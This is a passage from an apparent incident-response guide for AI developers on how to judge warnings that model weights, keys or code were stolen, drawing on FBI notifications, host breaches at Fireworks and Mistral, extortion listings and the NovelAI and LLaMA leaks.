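The person who answers should first check that the caller is genuine, since a criminal might pose as an agent to find out what the company knows. They should write down the caller's name and office, reveal nothing, and call back on the number listed on the agency's own website. Real agents don't ask for passwords or payment. If an agent arrives in person, reception can make the same call while the visitor waits.

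The message has to reach somebody who can act on it. Switchboard, reception and help-desk staff should have a written instruction to put any such call straight through to the head of security or a named deputy, at any hour. That person should tell a senior executive and the company's lawyer the same day. Meeting the local agents beforehand helps. Of the 14 organisations in the audit, 13 said they volunteered information to their local FBI office, and agents told the auditors that officials are much more likely to take a call from an agent they know.

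The developer should have its questions ready, because the first call may be short. Several of the questions below come from agents, who told DOJ OIG what makes a notice useful.

| Question for the agent | What the answer allows |
|---|---|
| Which network addresses were involved, at our end and the other? | Searching firewall and cloud records, and finding out whether the machine is ours or the host's |
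| Between which dates and times, and in which time zone? | Narrowing the search and checking whether logs from that period still exist |
| Which accounts or keys did the intruder use? | Comparing them with the list of accounts that could read the weights |
| What would the activity look like in our logs? | Searching for a particular program, file name or web address |
| Did you see data leave, or find our data somewhere else? | Telling a break-in from a theft |
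| If you found files, what are their names and sizes, and can we see a sample? | Checking whether they are ours, and which version |
| How old is this information, and is the intruder still active? | Deciding whether to cut off access immediately |
| Whom else have you told? | Working with the host, or recognising a duplicate warning |

The agent may be unable to answer some of these questions. Asking again a few days later and requesting an unclassified version may help, since agents sometimes get more information released. The DNC waited five months for its first timestamps.

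Before anyone starts searching, the developer should stop the automatic deletion of logs and copy those it has. It should also ask its cloud host in writing to keep the hypervisor, storage and network records, which the developer can't preserve itself. IT staff shouldn't reinstall or switch off a suspect machine until investigators have copied its disk and memory. If the agent has given a time window, the search should run well beyond it at both ends, in case someone confused time zones or the intruder got in earlier.

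The investigators should assume that the intruder can read their messages. Tamene kept the FBI's warnings out of the DNC's email, spoke to his supervisor in person or by phone, and used outside accounts to write to the agent. An AI developer could keep a few clean laptops and phones for this purpose, with accounts unconnected to the company's login system.

The FBI often asks a hacked company for its logs and for permission to watch the intruder on its network. The company can refuse unless there is a subpoena or other legal order. Watching may reveal who the intruder is and what else he has taken, but it also gives him more time, which is not worth the risk if he can reach the model weights. The company might agree on condition that it first moves the weights out of his reach, for example by revoking the keys that open them under the pretext of routine maintenance. Its lawyers can settle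 in advance what it will hand over and who must approve it, so that an urgent request isn't held up for days.

Finally, the developer and the agent should agree who may hear about the warning. Agencies often mark information with a colour under the Traffic Light Protocol. Red restricts it to named people, and amber to those in the recipient's organisation who need to know. Either marking could prevent the developer from telling its cloud host, whose logs it may need, so it should ask for permission to share the relevant addresses and times. It should also ask whether it may tell its board, insurer, outside investigators and any customers whose data may be involved.

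If a search finds nothing, the warning may still be correct. The developer should set a deadline, perhaps a week away, for either confirming the warning or bringing in a specialist firm with better tools.

### How far to trust a warning, or the lack of one

The US government first disclosed how many companies it had warned about breaches in March 2014. White House officials told industry executives that federal agents had notified more than 3,000 American companies in 2013 that hackers had broken into their systems. The companies ranged from local banks to large defence contractors, according to a report in the Press Herald. Brookings' *What Federal Cyber Breach Notifications Really Mean for Business* says that the FBI delivered about 2,000 of the notices in person or by phone.

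Such calls are common, but the figure doesn't measure how many were correct. By December 2017 the FBI's Cyber Guardian database held 20,803 notifications, but the FBI called their recipients "targeted entities" because it couldn't always tell whether an intruder had got in or had only tried. In the DNC's case, the FBI correctly listed staff to whom the Dukes had sent fraudulent emails, but the spam filter had stopped nearly all the emails, and the recipient of the one that got through deleted it unopened. A developer could likewise receive an accurate warning without having lost anything.

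The auditors also gave up trying to calculate how late the warnings were on average, because at least 61 notices in the database were dated earlier than the incidents they described. Homeland Security had failed to record most of its own notices there, so two agencies could warn the same company without realising it. Two calls about one intrusion may therefore rest on the same intelligence, so the second shouldn't count as confirmation of the first.

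Many hacking targets never get a warning. The Associated Press obtained a list of more than 500 people in the United States whose Gmail accounts Fancy Bear, the second group at the DNC, had tried to break into in 2015 and 2016. Talking Points Memo's *FBI Failed To Alert Victims Of Russia-Linked Group's Email Hacking Attempts* reports that AP journalists interviewed nearly 80 of them and found two who had learned of the attempts from the FBI. An unnamed FBI source told the AP that the bureau had to prioritise because of the number of targets, according to SC Magazine. The FBI might well give higher priority to a company that has lost its model weights, since these targets were individuals and many of the attempts may have failed. Even so, a developer can't take the lack of a warning from the FBI as a sign that its weights are safe.

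### Warnings to AI developers

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece The Cipher Brief published before the White House released its AI Action Plan, urges American intelligence agencies to look for foreign attempts to steal unreleased models and to warn the developers quickly. It mentions a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system and the 2024 charges against a former Google employee, but gives no example of a government telling a developer that its weights or secrets had been taken.

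The lack of a public example is only weak evidence that such warnings don't happen. Agencies deliver notices privately and often can't discuss the intelligence behind them. The US government warned more than 3,000 companies in 2013 and didn't reveal the number until the following year. A few AI developers could have received warnings without anyone else knowing. It is just as possible that no agency has ever seen stolen weights, or that one has seen them without recognising them.

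A developer can help investigators recognise its stolen weights. An agent who finds a two-terabyte file called "backup_7" on a seized server has no obvious way of telling whose it is. The developer could give its FBI contact the exact sizes of its weight files and their hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. The hashes don't reveal the weights, but an investigator can compare them with the hash of a suspicious file. This method fails if the thief has changed the file at all, for instance by quantising the model, so the developer should also name somebody who can examine a suspect file at short notice.

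The Cipher Brief's piece also recommends that the government designate AI and advanced computing as critical infrastructure and make one agency responsible for supporting it. That might affect whom CISA calls, because its October strategy prioritizes the infrastructure most essential to the country. The strategy contains little about AI, according to The Vanguard USA.

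## Handling a warning from a cloud host, a customer or a reporter

A developer may also learn of a theft from the company that hosts its machines, from a customer or supplier, or from a journalist. These informants don't need an intelligence agency's permission to share what they know, so they can be more specific than an FBI agent. But a host reporting a break-in is describing its own failure, often before it understands what happened, and other informants may know only a fragment. Waymo, the self-driving car company, received a drawing of a rival's circuit board because a supplier copied it into an email, apparently by mistake.

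### Two break-ins at Fireworks

Fireworks, the company whose breaches exposed Notion's chats, holds keys, datasets and sometimes models for its customers. In the first break-in, somebody misused internal credentials that gave access to environment variables, the settings where programs keep passwords and keys, in jobs that evaluate models. Fireworks began notifying customers on 7 October 2026, the day after it found out, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that Fireworks at first found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, personal information or prompts.

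In the second break-in, the intruder came through Fireworks' cloud provider and ran unauthorised programs on the startup's development machines. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says the intruder reached tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

Other dates come from the customers. *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* (Gil) summarises Uber's notices to state officials, and *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (Infobae, 2026) gives Notion's timeline.

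| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds the misuse of its credentials | 林 |
| 9 October | Fireworks tells Uber that hackers used the credentials to enter Uber's account | Gil |
| 13 October | Uber determines that they reached its data, including drivers' personal information | Gil |
| 24 October | An intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines | 林 |
| 30 October | Cursor, which makes a code editor, warns its customers of an attack | Inc. Russia |
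| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders reached a small set of data, apparently synthetic test data | Infobae |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that they may have reached real customer data | Infobae |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms the list, which includes Notion's chat transcripts | Infobae |
| 9 November | Fireworks adds billing data, datasets and incomplete models to its bulletin | Infobae |
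| 13 November | Cursor says its attack began with a key it had given Fireworks | Inc. Russia |

### Which break-in exposed the models

Press reports disagree on which break-in the model weights were lost in. Inc. Russia describes only the second break-in and lists the weights among the losses. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* lists the weights without assigning them to either break-in.

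Fireworks' wording suggests that the models were affected in the first break-in. In the update that TechRadar quotes, the company says that when it published the bulletin it knew only of access to stored secrets, such as those in evaluation jobs, but has since found "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. The evaluation jobs were part of the first break-in. Fireworks describes the second separately and says only that it led to "additional customer data impact". Infobae and UNN also assign the models to the first break-in, but they may be relying on the same bulletin, so their agreement adds little. The second break-in could have exposed weights too, since "customer data" is broad enough to include them.

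It isn't clear what Fireworks means by incomplete models. UNN calls them partially created, which suggests they were still in training. 林 writes of incomplete weights, which could mean finished models with some files missing. A thief might be able to run a model saved halfway through training, but not one that lacks half its files. "Impact" doesn't show whether the intruder copied the models or only had access to them. An owner would need the file names, sizes and access records to find out.

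The public learned about the models 34 days after Fireworks found the first break-in. Fireworks may have told their owners sooner.

### What Uber, Notion and Cursor learned

Uber cut its data connections with Fireworks as soon as it heard of the first break-in, and four days later it knew that the intruder had reached drivers' personal information. Fireworks took much longer to change what it said publicly. On 7 November, Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) still cited the bulletin's statement that Fireworks had found no evidence of access to models, training data or prompts. A customer who relied on the bulletin would have been almost four weeks behind Uber. The number of known victims also grew. Gil counts at least 7,870 drivers from notices in three states, while Inc. Russia reports that Uber is notifying nearly 150,000.

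Notion's losses came from the second break-in, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*. Fireworks' first message, nine days after the intrusion, was reassuring, but Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next day and deleted everything it had stored there. Five days later, it had the confirmed list. It contacted affected customers on 9 November, and on 11 November it revoked access keys it had found in their messages.

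The transcripts came from Insights, a feature that shows a company's administrators how their staff use Notion's AI assistant. Most didn't identify the author or the workspace, which may have made them easy to mistake for test data, though that is a guess. Notion told its users that Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep Notion's data. As Infobae points out, Notion didn't explain in its notice why Fireworks had the transcripts. An AI developer in Notion's position should ask its host what data it holds, whatever the contract requires.

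Deleting the data prevented further theft from that store, but a customer who deletes everything immediately may be unable to check the host's account of what happened. The customer should first save a list of its files there, with their sizes, dates and hashes, and get the host to preserve a copy of the data for the investigators. If the host later says that an intruder took a two-terabyte file, the customer can tell whether it held weights.

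An attacker used credentials from the exposed information to publish a malicious extension for Cursor's editor. Infobae reported on 7 November that Alex Stamos, the head of security at Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, had publicly linked the attack to keys stolen from Fireworks. He called this preliminary, and neither company's statements confirmed it. Six days later Cursor said that the attack had begun with its Fireworks key. Fireworks' other customers could have replaced their keys when they heard Stamos's claim, without waiting for confirmation.

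### When the customer sees it first

Customers sometimes discover a break-in at their host. In 2023, a Chinese-linked espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email on Microsoft's servers. Staff at the US State Department noticed unusual access to mailboxes on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day, about a month after the group's first known access. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that reported on the intrusion in 2024, found that the department had been paying for a more detailed log and had written its own alert for it. Customers on cheaper plans didn't get that log.

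Microsoft also corrected its explanation of the theft. In September 2023 it said the key had probably escaped in a crash dump, a record a computer saves when a program fails. In March 2024 it said it had not found a dump containing the key.

If a customer that buys access to an AI developer's models reports requests it didn't make, the developer's support team should tell the security team the same day, because the intruder may have got in through the developer. The customer may instead have leaked its own key. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* describes a study by the security company Wiz, which found that 65% of 50 leading AI companies had exposed working secrets on GitHub. One had leaked tokens that opened about a thousand private models. A single customer's complaint is therefore weak evidence of a break-in at the developer, but similar complaints from several customers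 who share nothing but the developer are much stronger evidence.

### When a reporter knows first

On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum was using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Bloomberg, the group had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, two weeks earlier. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a system that one of its outside contractors used.

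On the public record, Bloomberg's reporting came first. Anthropic's statement referred to that reporting and did not mention any internal alarm, though its security staff may have noticed something earlier without announcing it.

The group used the model but did not copy its weights. Anthropic could stop such use by cutting off access through the vendor, whereas nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. The users could still have saved the model's answers, and somebody with enough answers could use them to train another model by distillation.

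Reporters can also reveal which supplier lost the data. Uber's notices to state officials did not name the supplier, but Whittaker's *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach* identified it as Fireworks. Fireworks confirmed that it had found unauthorised access but did not address his questions.

### Finding out what the host knows

Wiz warned every company whose secrets it had found on GitHub, but half of the warnings got no reply or didn't get through. To avoid missing a warning, a developer should publish a security address that somebody reads every day, and give each host and supplier the phone number of a named person. The developer's support staff, press staff and switchboard all need written instructions to pass any report of a breach to the head of security immediately.

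That person should write down exactly what the informant says and treat it as provisional. "No evidence of access" may mean that the host searched complete records and found nothing, or that it had few records to search. The developer should ask:

- which systems the host logged, and for how long it keeps the logs
- whether the logs show someone reading or copying a file, or only logging in
- whether the intruder could have changed or deleted them
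- which accounts and storage areas the stolen credentials could open, whether or not anyone saw the intruder open them

Railway, another hosting company that was broken into that October, gave a fairly precise answer. According to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, its database logs showed that the intruder had searched for variables whose names matched AI providers' keys. Railway said the intruder had decrypted the variables of at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. An upper limit is more useful to a customer than a phrase like "a limited number of accounts", because the customer can ask whether its workspace is among those counted.

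The developer should also agree on dates for updates during the first call. It might ask for one the next day and then one every three days until the host's investigators finish, even if there is nothing new. If the host hires an outside firm, as Fireworks did with Unit 42, the investigative arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the developer could ask to see the parts of the firm's report that concern its own files. It shouldn't close the case before then because of one reassuring update.

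A supplier can take weeks to say what it lost. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an outside company, to analyse traffic on its site for programmers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Warns of Mixpanel Data Breach Impacting API Users* reports that an attacker got into Mixpanel's systems on 9 November 2025, and that Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day and said it hadn't affected ChatGPT. But in a question-and-answer page about the incident, OpenAI says Mixpanel may have logged details of a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help tickets or logged in to the programmers' site. It says it had already notified them. Public statements may leave out people whom the company has told privately, so a customer should ask about its own account.

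### Replacing keys before the scope is known

The developer should replace every key that the host held without waiting for these answers. Infobae reports that Wiz traced two companies' keys from one of the breached platforms and found that somebody tested them with a single request within 30 minutes of the theft. On the fourth day, one key began to receive about 800,000 requests over 30 hours. The other went unused until the seventh day, when a single address sent about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. The thieves' aim was probably LLMjacking, which means running AI models on somebody else's account or selling that access to others. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes victims who lost more than $100,000 in a day and, in some attacks, up to $1 million in total.

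The days between a thief's test of a stolen key and heavy use of it give the owner a chance to act, but a thief who wants weights has no reason to wait. The owner should first revoke keys that give access to the weights or the training code, then any that can create new keys or accounts. Fireworks warned its customers that deleting a key from a hosting platform doesn't cancel it. The owner has to revoke it with the company that issued it.

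Replacing keys takes some hours of work and may briefly interrupt a service, so little is lost if the warning turns out to be false. After an alert from Wiz on 30 October, Northflank, another host, told its customers to assume that an intruder had taken all their environment variables, even though it did not yet know how far the break-in had gone.

Revoking a key doesn't bring back anything the thief already copied. For each key that could open stored weights, the developer should search the storage logs for reads from unfamiliar addresses, going back to the day it gave the host the key. These reads may look routine because the thief used a valid key, but they are easy to spot if the developer's own scripts always run from the same few addresses.

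### Logging a reporter's questions

A reporter who asks whether a company has lost a model may know something that its security staff don't. The press office should record the time, the exact wording of the question, any file names or screenshots, and the reporter's deadline, and pass all of it to the head of security before replying. The record is useful even if the story never appears, because the company can compare the details if a second reporter asks a similar question a month later.

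The press office can ask the reporter for details that the security team could check without learning who the source is, such as the date of a screenshot or the name of a system. It shouldn't press for the source's identity, which reporters usually protect. It shouldn't deny a breach until somebody has looked into it, but it can say "We are investigating" once somebody has started.

Some tips are wrong. Wiz also collected social media posts about an attack on RunPod, another hosting company, but the attack was still unconfirmed when Infobae reported on the posts. A reporter may be repeating a rumour, or a criminal may have approached the press to put pressure on a company. Nobody has measured how often reporters' questions are unfounded. A question that mentions an internal project name or an unreleased model deserves an immediate search of the logs, because whoever supplied that detail has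 worked with or seen the company's material.

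## Judging an extortion demand or a leak-site listing

Some thieves announce the theft themselves, as attackers did in 14% of the break-ins in Mandiant's figures for 2025. A ransom email or a leak-site listing can be better evidence than a decoy alert or an FBI call, because the sender may show real files. But the sender also profits from making the theft look bigger or more recent than it was.

### How data extortion runs

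Extortionists usually copy the data, then write to the owner privately and demand payment for their silence. If the owner refuses or doesn't answer, they post a listing on a leak site, often with a deadline and a few sample files. After the deadline they sell the data or publish it for free. Some skip the private demand, and the owner may hear about the listing from a journalist or a researcher who watches the site.

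In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into the chip designer Nvidia and claimed to have copied about a terabyte of data. Besides money, it demanded that Nvidia remove a limit that slowed its graphics cards when they mined cryptocurrency, and later that it publish the source code of its drivers. Nvidia said it had become aware of the intrusion on 23 February. On 1 March it confirmed that the attacker had taken employees' login details and some proprietary information and had begun to publish them, but it didn't confirm that a terabyte had been copied. Within days, researchers found malicious programs signed with Nvidia's certificates, which computers use to check who made a piece of software.

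Extortionists have to tell the owner about the theft to demand payment for keeping it quiet. They also have to prove that they hold something, so the samples are often real. They can more easily exaggerate everything else, since the price depends on what the owner fears, or a buyer hopes, is in the rest of the archive.

Reputation limits this a little, because a group that sells often needs buyers to believe it. A new seller has no reputation to lose, and anyone can use an established group's name. A London jury found in 2023 that two teenagers had taken part in Lapsus$'s hacking, and somebody was still claiming thefts as Lapsus$ in 2026.

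### The supply-chain attack of May 2026

TanStack is a collection of free software for building user interfaces. Developers download it more than 177 million times a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. On 11 May 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP exploited weaknesses in how TanStack publishes its software. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the group released 84 malicious files across 42 packages, and that the wider campaign hit more than 170 packages that day. The malware searched developers' computers for keys to code repositories, cloud accounts and password managers, then used some of those keys to spread into other companies' packages.

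OpenAI found the malware on two employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) reports that the intruder got into a limited number of the internal code repositories that the two employees could open. The company says it "confirmed" that only a limited amount of credential material, and no other information or code, left those repositories. This is a stronger claim than the one it makes about user data and its intellectual property generally, which is that it found no evidence of theft. The statement is OpenAI's own, though it had hired an outside forensic firm.

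The repositories also held the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI replaced them and gave Mac users until 12 June to update, which seems a sensible precaution given Nvidia's experience. OpenAI also admitted that the two devices lacked new security settings that would have blocked the download, because it was still introducing them in stages.

The French developer Mistral AI published its own notice, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), on 12 May. It describes how the attack led to poisoned versions of the software that customers use to connect to Mistral's models. One of them stole credentials from any Linux machine that loaded it. Mistral traced the problem to a developer's device, reported "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure" and closed the investigation on 14 May. It didn't mention anybody copying its repositories.

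News of a poisoned package can warn a developer before any demand arrives. The developer can look up which machines installed the package, list every repository those machines could read, and search the logs for copying. It should also check that the malware has gone. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that this malware hid in the settings of the programming tools Claude Code and VS Code, so removing the package didn't remove it.

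### What TeamPCP offered for sale

TeamPCP then advertised about 450 of Mistral's repositories, some 5 gigabytes, for $25,000. It said it would sell to only one buyer, and would publish everything for free if nobody bought the archive within a week. Mistral could buy it too, and CNews, a Russian technology site, reports that the group offered to delete the data if it did. Clubic put the deadline at about 19 or 20 May, so the post must have appeared around 12 or 13 May. The thieves said they had rushed to copy the repositories before Mistral noticed and revoked the keys.

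A Mistral spokesperson confirmed the intrusion to reporters, saying that attackers had temporarily compromised a code-management system on 12 May and had reached only non-critical repositories. The spokesperson said that no customer data, hosted service or research environment was involved. Mistral left the code-management system out of its notice, perhaps because it doesn't count the system as part of its "global infrastructure". It isn't clear whether Mistral knew about the copying before TeamPCP advertised it.

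The post proved little. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reported that it contained no downloadable samples, only the names of 24 archives and advice to check the group's identity against the notes it had left in earlier attacks. Some of the names would have been easy to invent. Mistral publishes open tools called mistral-inference, mistral-finetune and mistral-common, and the post listed all three with "-internal" added. Another archive, "xformers", has the same name as a public library from Meta. The name "pfizer-rfp-2025" would have been harder to guess, and suggests a bid for work with the drug company Pfizer.

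The two sides disagreed about the code's value. TeamPCP said Mistral used it to train, fine-tune, test and run models. Each side had a motive for its claim, but some details favour Mistral. Only four of the 24 names refer to fine-tuning or inference (running a finished model), while others refer to finance, law, customer service and a website. According to the spokesperson, the thieves also sent an excerpt from a repository, which dealt with customer accounts, subscriptions and billing. A seller with valuable training code would have good reason to show some of it, but might also hold it back for a buyer.

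The 5-gigabyte archive was too small to contain the full weights of a large model. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it could hold only about 10 billion parameters, and weights barely shrink when compressed. But it could easily have contained the code for training a large model, or keys to the storage where the weights are kept.

### Testing the September claim

On 17 September 2026 another seller offered "mistral.ai Source Code" on a criminal forum (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*). Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. According to *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026), the code on sale looked a lot like the code from May. If the seller was reselling the May files, that would explain both the offer and the denial, because the seller could have real files without having broken in.

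Four tests can separate a new theft from an old one.

| Test | If yes | If no | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the samples match internal copies? | The files are genuine, but could still be old | The seller has invented or altered them, or they come from somewhere else | Only the company |
| Does any file postdate 12 May? | The May copying can't be the source | The files may be old, or a new thief took old files | Anyone with samples can read the dates; only the company can confirm them |
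| Do any leaked keys still work? | Either the theft is new or the company failed to revoke a key in May | The company may have revoked them since May or only last week | Only the company or the service that issued the key |
| Does the file list overlap with the May list? | Expected from a resale, and also from a second theft | Probably a new theft or a fake | Anyone with both lists |

The first test is quick if the seller provides a repository with its history. Git, the tool programmers usually use to store code, gives each saved change a hash computed from the files and all earlier changes. The company can search its own repository for the latest hash. A seller can't make up a change that produces a matching hash, so a match shows that the copy is genuine. If the seller sends only loose files, the company can compare them with every version it has stored. Either way, it should check that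 it hasn't published the same files, since anyone could have downloaded them.

A genuine copy can also show when the theft happened. Suppose Mistral's engineers saved a change to a repository at 16:00 on Monday and another at 10:00 on Tuesday, and the stolen copy includes the first but not the second. If the thief copied the whole repository, he did it between those two times. This evidence is more reliable than the dates written in the files, which a seller can edit. If he edits a date in the Git history, though, the commit's hash changes and no longer matches the company's.

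For the third test, the company should look up the keys in its own records. A key created after 12 May can't have been in an archive copied that day. Outsiders shouldn't try the keys, since using somebody else's credentials may be a crime and would leave traces that look like another intruder's. If a key still works, the company should revoke it immediately and search the logs for its use, no matter where the seller got it.

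Overlap between the lists is weaker evidence of a resale than it looks, because a company keeps most of its repositories from May to September and a thief who broke in again would take many of the same ones. Names that weren't in the May archive are more informative, but Hackread printed only 24 of about 450, so someone with only that list can't tell whether another name is new. Someone with both archives can compare their hashes. The archives record when each file arrived on the thief's disk, so a second theft would normally produce different archive files even if the code hadn't changed, and identical hashes would point strongly to a resale.

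Outsiders could see the resemblance to May, but they had to rely on Mistral's account of the other tests. If the seller is willing to talk, the company can also ask for a file it chooses, such as the latest version of something in "dashboard". A seller who holds only a few samples can't supply it, and one with the May archive will supply a version from May. The company shouldn't name a project that started after May, because that would reveal the project to the seller.

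### Mercor, a supplier to several AI developers

An extortion claim against a supplier can concern several developers at once. Mercor, for example, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. In March 2026 criminals inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a free tool that connects programs to AI services. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* says the malicious versions were available for roughly 40 minutes. Mercor confirmed that it was one of the thousands of companies affected.

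Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen more than 4 terabytes from Mercor, which hadn't validated that figure. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* reports that the samples the group posted referred to data from Slack, a workplace chat service, and to a ticketing system. The samples also included two videos that supposedly showed Mercor's AI systems talking to contractors. Mercor's spokesperson wouldn't say whether anyone had accessed customers' or contractors' data.

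Meta stopped all its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI kept its projects going but investigated whether its training data might have been exposed. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic investigated too. Anthropic declined to comment, according to a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. All three companies had to decide how to respond before they knew whether the thieves had anything of theirs.

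The developers worried about their methods as well as people's personal details. A company like Mercor may hold the tasks a developer wants experts to write, the rules for grading answers, and examples of good work. A competitor could use these to infer which abilities the developer is trying to improve and how.

The amount of data claimed is little help in judging how serious the theft is. At 1 gigabyte an hour, 4 terabytes would be 4,000 hours of video, while a complete set of grading rules might fit in a few megabytes. Each customer should ask the supplier which of its projects were on the affected systems, then search the published samples for its own project names, staff and instructions. A customer that words its instructions slightly differently for each supplier can also tell which supplier lost them.

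### Mistakes in both directions

A listing that offers no proof may still be true. On 19 May 2026 TeamPCP claimed to be selling about 4,000 of GitHub's own private repositories. The blog trackr.live was wary of the large, round number, which came without a breakdown. CPO Magazine's *GitHub Hacker Claims Security Breach Involved About 4,000 Internal Repositories* reports that GitHub then confirmed the theft of at least 3,800, so the claim was inflated by about 5% at most. A week earlier, TeamPCP had also been right about at least the break-in at Mistral, though its post had no downloadable samples. A seller may keep a listing vague to avoid giving anything away.

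The opposite mistake is to announce a new breach because the files are real. If Mistral had done so in September because of old code, its customers might have replaced keys and questioned their contracts for no reason. The announcement would also have helped the seller, because a victim's confirmation makes stolen files easier to sell.

GitHub's first statement avoided both mistakes. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company said it was investigating unauthorised access to its internal repositories, had no evidence yet that customer information stored elsewhere was affected, and would notify customers if that changed. A developer can say something similar within hours, then publish its test results when they are ready. It should not call a claim false when it has only established that some of the samples are old, because the seller may have mixed old files with new ones.

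The developer can take other steps before it knows whether the claim is true. It can revoke any keys that appear in the samples, stop the deletion of logs and check who has read the weight files. These steps waste a day's work if the claim turns out to be recycled, but ignoring a true claim may leave the thief with working keys to the weights.

Staff should save the original message, including the headers that show its route, and forward it to the head of security and the lawyers without replying. Only one person should communicate with the sender. Investigators should open sample files on a machine that isn't connected to the company's network, since criminals can hide malware in them. Someone on the developer's staff or at a security firm should also watch the leak sites, because a thief may list the developer there without contacting it.

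### What payment secures

A payment may delay publication or persuade a group not to publish. It can't guarantee deletion, because the owner has no way to check that the thief hasn't kept another copy. When Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners seized the servers of the extortion group LockBit in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had paid. PowerSchool, which makes software for schools, paid after a theft in December 2024 and said in May 2025 that somebody was using the same data to extort school districts.

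An exclusive sale is no safer, because the seller can sell the same archive twice and the buyer can pass it on. If the September seller was offering the May archive, at least one more person probably had the code by then, so Mistral could learn something about how far it had spread even from a recycled listing.

Paying TeamPCP would have given Mistral a copy of the archive, which could have shown exactly what the thieves had taken and when. But Mistral could have learned much of this from its own records by listing the repositories that the stolen keys opened. Payment also funds further theft and can be illegal if the group is under sanctions, so lawyers should review any offer before anyone negotiates.

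The case for paying is weakest when the thief has the weights. Personal records and embarrassing emails do most harm when they become public, so paying to keep them private has some value even if the thief keeps a copy. But anyone able to run stolen weights can use them in private, and the developer would never know whether other copies remained after it paid. A developer can make stolen credentials worthless by replacing them, but it can't change weights that somebody else already has.

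## Checking model files that appear online

Some thieves and leakers post the whole model online, whereas an extortionist shows only a few samples. The developer can download the posted files and compare them with its own, so it can verify this signal more thoroughly than a ransom note or an FBI call. The best-documented cases are the leaks of models from NovelAI, Meta and Mistral.

### NovelAI, October 2022

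NovelAI, a subscription service run by the company Anlatan, writes stories and draws anime-style pictures. On 6 October 2022, three days after the picture generator opened, somebody broke into the company's GitHub account and other code repositories. When the company announced the break-in on Twitter soon afterwards, users of the forum 4chan were already sharing the image model and its source code by torrent, which lets users pass pieces of a file to each other without a central server. The announcement didn't make clear whether staff had noticed the intruder before the files appeared. *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, an anonymous guide for users, identifies the leaked model as the company's first, known as V1.

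Anlatan spent the following weeks asking websites to remove copies. *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces two complaints that Anlatan sent to Google on 12 November about notebooks (web pages that run code on Google's computers) that somebody was using to distribute the leaked files. *Takedown notices*, Hugging Face's list of the removal requests it has received, includes one from NovelAI dated 22 November.

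On 30 November, Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to remove a repository that linked to the leaked files and contained a copy of the company's server code. The request also listed 23 forks, which are copies made by other users. Anlatan said this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing its model and code. The repository was called "ImageAI-4chan-lowvram-ver", but 16 of the forks had names beginning with "NovelAI", so the user had probably renamed the original. A search for the product's name would have found most of the forks but missed the original.

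Nobody has publicly identified the intruder. The company itself published V1's weights for research and personal use in August 2024, according to the dates in NovelAI's *nai-anime-v1-full*.

### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whom it approved case by case. On 3 March, a torrent link appeared on 4chan. According to CyberScoop, somebody also filed a request to add a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page. Any approved researcher could have passed the files on without a break-in.

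Meta didn't clearly confirm the leak to journalists. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that the company didn't deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Meta's removal requests came closer to confirming it. Hugging Face received one on 6 March, three days after the link appeared. On 20 March, a contractor acting for Meta asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl and identified LLaMA as Meta's property (Meta, 2023).

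The programmer who published llama-dl, shawwn, told The Verge that he had downloaded the model from Facebook, not from 4chan. If so, the model got from Meta to the public by at least two routes, and tracing the 4chan copy would have explained only one of them. Nobody has publicly identified the person who posted the torrent.

### Miqu, January 2024

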